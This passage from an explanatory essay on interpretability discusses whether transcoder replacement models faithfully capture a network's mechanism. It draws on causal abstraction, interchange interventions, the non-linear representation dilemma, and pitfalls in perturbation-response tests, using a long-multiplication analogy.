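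The requirement also fixes only the values at each step, not how the model arrives at them. A third program could look up 23 × 1, 23 × 2, 23 × 3 and so on in a table. It would show the same totals as repeated addition, but none of them would depend on the one before. If 92 were changed to 93 partway through, repeated addition would give 323, while the table program would still give 322.

A CLT can work like the table program when its early features write a late layer's output. This weakens Olah's reply more when more of each layer's output comes from features at earlier layers. The reply applies almost as well as it does to PLTs if nearly all of the output comes from features at the same layer. If very little comes from those features, matching the original after every layer is almost no evidence about whether the late layer uses the intermediate results.

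PLTs also have a little of this freedom. The residual stream contains much of what the embeddings and early layers wrote, so a feature at layer 10 could read that information instead of the intermediate result that the original MLP uses. But it would have to redo the missing steps in a single layer, which limits how many it could skip.

### Correct predictions or correct steps

The multiplication example was a reply to a reader who cared about unfaithfulness only when it makes a circuit's predictions wrong on unfamiliar inputs. The reader suggested giving the XOR network inputs other than 1 and −1 to see whether the CLT went wrong. Lange's team liked the suggestion but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement than correct predictions. Another reader asked whether the circuit matters at all if a single layer can compute the same function. The answer was that a CLT is meant to show how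 the original model solved the task, and perfect reconstruction alone does not show that.

Repeated addition and long multiplication are equally good explanations of a network that multiplies correctly if only new inputs matter, but not if the network itself changes. Suppose further training damages the network's memory that 3 × 4 = 12. A network that uses long multiplication would then get 23 × 14 wrong, while one that uses repeated addition would not. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), one thing researchers want from an explanation is help predicting behaviour in new settings and after further training.

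The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. A replacement model that uses the wrong steps will often make wrong predictions, whether about new inputs or about edited or retrained networks. Olah worries about unfaithful transcoders partly for this reason, since a different mechanism may generalise differently. He treats needlessly complicated explanations as a separate and less serious problem, because researchers can still learn true things from a transcoder that captures the right mechanism clumsily. The two sides still disagree about whether differences in steps matter when no new input, edit or training would ever reveal them, but few practical decisions are likely to depend on such differences.

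### What counts as a corresponding perturbation

The inference relies on "corresponding" perturbations, and the multiplication example shows that the correspondence is not always obvious. It is unclear, for instance, whether one partial product corresponds to one addition or to ten. Causal abstraction is a theory that makes this precise. It treats a network and a simpler algorithm as two sets of variables, each computed from earlier ones. A map $\tau$ translates states of the network $L$ into states of the algorithm $H$, and a second map $\omega$ translates interventions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention $i$ that the maps cover,

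$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

In words, intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

To compare repeated addition with long multiplication for 23 × 14, we could map the total after four additions, 92, to the first partial product, map the final answers to each other, and ignore all the other totals. Long multiplication then correctly summarises repeated addition, because changing the 92 to any other value has the same effect on the answer in both. Long multiplication is no longer a correct summary if the map also includes the other totals. Whether two procedures share a mechanism therefore depends on how much detail the comparison includes.

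Geiger and colleagues give another example, a task with two pairs of objects where the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. One circuit checks each pair separately and then compares the two results. The other also checks the first pair, but doesn't use the result and computes the answer directly from all four objects. The two circuits always give the same answer. Reversing the result for the first pair distinguishes them, because it changes the answer only in the first circuit. However, if the map between the circuits may also translate that perturbation into a change in how the second circuit computes its answer, the second circuit counts as implementing the first.

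Researchers mostly use interchange interventions, which set a variable to the value it takes on a different input. The usual score is the share of these interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls this share interchange intervention accuracy. *MIB* (2025), an interpretability benchmark, treats a match as "a piece of evidence" for the hypothesised algorithm, which seems the right strength of claim.

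### Maps that make every algorithm fit

Whether an algorithm counts as an abstraction of a network depends heavily on which maps between them are allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function of each layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, with interventions restricted to values that inputs can produce. The most important of the proof's five assumptions are that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input and that every possible output can be reached from every layer. Roughly, if a layer's activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can compute from them whatever value the algorithm would have computed, and the researcher then credits the map's computation to the network.

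The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names recur. With a flexible non-linear map, this algorithm perfectly matched models of every size while their weights were still random. After training, the match was less accurate for the two smallest models, which never learned the task. With a linear map, the match's accuracy roughly followed the 410-million-parameter model's performance on the task and was nearly perfect only when training was complete.

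However, the flexible maps had low accuracy when the test sentences used names missing from the map's training data. Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, which showed that if computation is defined loosely, it is trivial for a physical system to implement a computation. Geiger and colleagues accept that the network implements the algorithm even under such a map, but they deny that this explains much unless it helps to predict what the network does on new inputs.

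Response tests on replacement models mostly avoid this problem because nobody fits a map to make the responses agree. The experimenter adds the same vector at the same layer and position in both models, then compares the same activations. When the perturbation changes a feature, the transcoder's decoder vectors determine the edit, but training fixed those vectors before the test. Researchers still have some freedom when they try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect, but far less than a flexible map would give them.

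Even with a fixed map, a good match does not guarantee that the explanation is unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several different algorithms were causally aligned with the same network and several circuits reproduced its behaviour. Similarly, two transcoders with mostly different features might both respond like the original network.

### Whether behaviour can ever be enough

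*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects more generally that calling a CLT faithful because its outputs match the original's relies on a behavioural criterion. That criterion counts two mechanisms as equally faithful when they always give the same output in the tests, even if the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the original.

The objection clearly holds for output matching, as the multiplication example shows. It also applies to response agreement, because a response is behaviour measured inside the model. But it is weaker there because, although any finite set of perturbations can miss a difference, the experimenter can always try another, such as changing the 14 after the first partial product.

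If two models responded the same way to every possible intervention on every variable, there would probably be no difference in mechanism left at that level of description. Geiger and colleagues take a broadly interventionist view, on which a causal explanation describes what would happen if things were different. On this view, models that matched on every intervention would have the same causal structure. In practice, nobody can test every intervention. The paper on natural language autoencoders treats interventions on the original model as the best available check on whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that the role it gives an internal state is the role that state really plays.

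### When disagreement is misleading

A mismatch in responses does not prove that two models have different mechanisms. Models that share a mechanism must respond alike only if the experimenter treats them the same way, and the standard test freezes normalisation denominators in the replacement model but not in the original network. Even perfect transcoders would therefore produce some disagreement.

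Unnatural perturbations can also cause misleading disagreement. Suppose two programs both use long multiplication, but one stores fractions and the other drops them. If an experimenter changes an intermediate value from 92 to 92.5, one program gives 322.5 and the other 322. This difference is real, but it isn't evidence of how they multiply whole numbers, because no whole-number input produces 92.5. A random vector added to the residual stream can likewise expose differences in states that text never produces.

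Interchange interventions reduce this risk because every value they insert comes from a real input, although the combination of values may still be unusual. Researchers could perturb replacement models in the same way, by swapping in part of a layer's activations from another prompt. A mismatch would then be much stronger evidence of a different mechanism. However, such tests could miss errors that appear only far from ordinary text, and those errors matter to anyone who wants to rely on the replacement model for unfamiliar inputs.

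Some differences also have no effect on the output. For example, Shabalin and Piotrowski improved the reconstruction of MLP outputs without improving the predictions. Side effects of superposition could similarly cause harmless disagreement. One could check this by copying the replacement model's perturbed activations at some layer into the original model, running the remaining layers, and comparing the output with that of the original's own perturbed run. If the outputs match, the disagreement at that layer did not affect the output on that prompt, though it might on another.

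A mismatch can also arise because the replacement model leaves out a mechanism. If the original model compensates for an ablation and the replacement does not, their responses will differ even if the replacement captures the main route correctly. The graph would be incomplete, but the connections it shows could still be correct.

Finally, the result may depend on the details of the experiment. Miller and colleagues identified six ways in which ablation experiments commonly vary. Using a more precise method on the same language models, they found two published circuits much less faithful than reported, including one for sentences about who gave something to whom. A mismatch between a replacement model and the original is therefore more convincing if it persists when experimenters vary the kind of perturbation, its size and what stays frozen.
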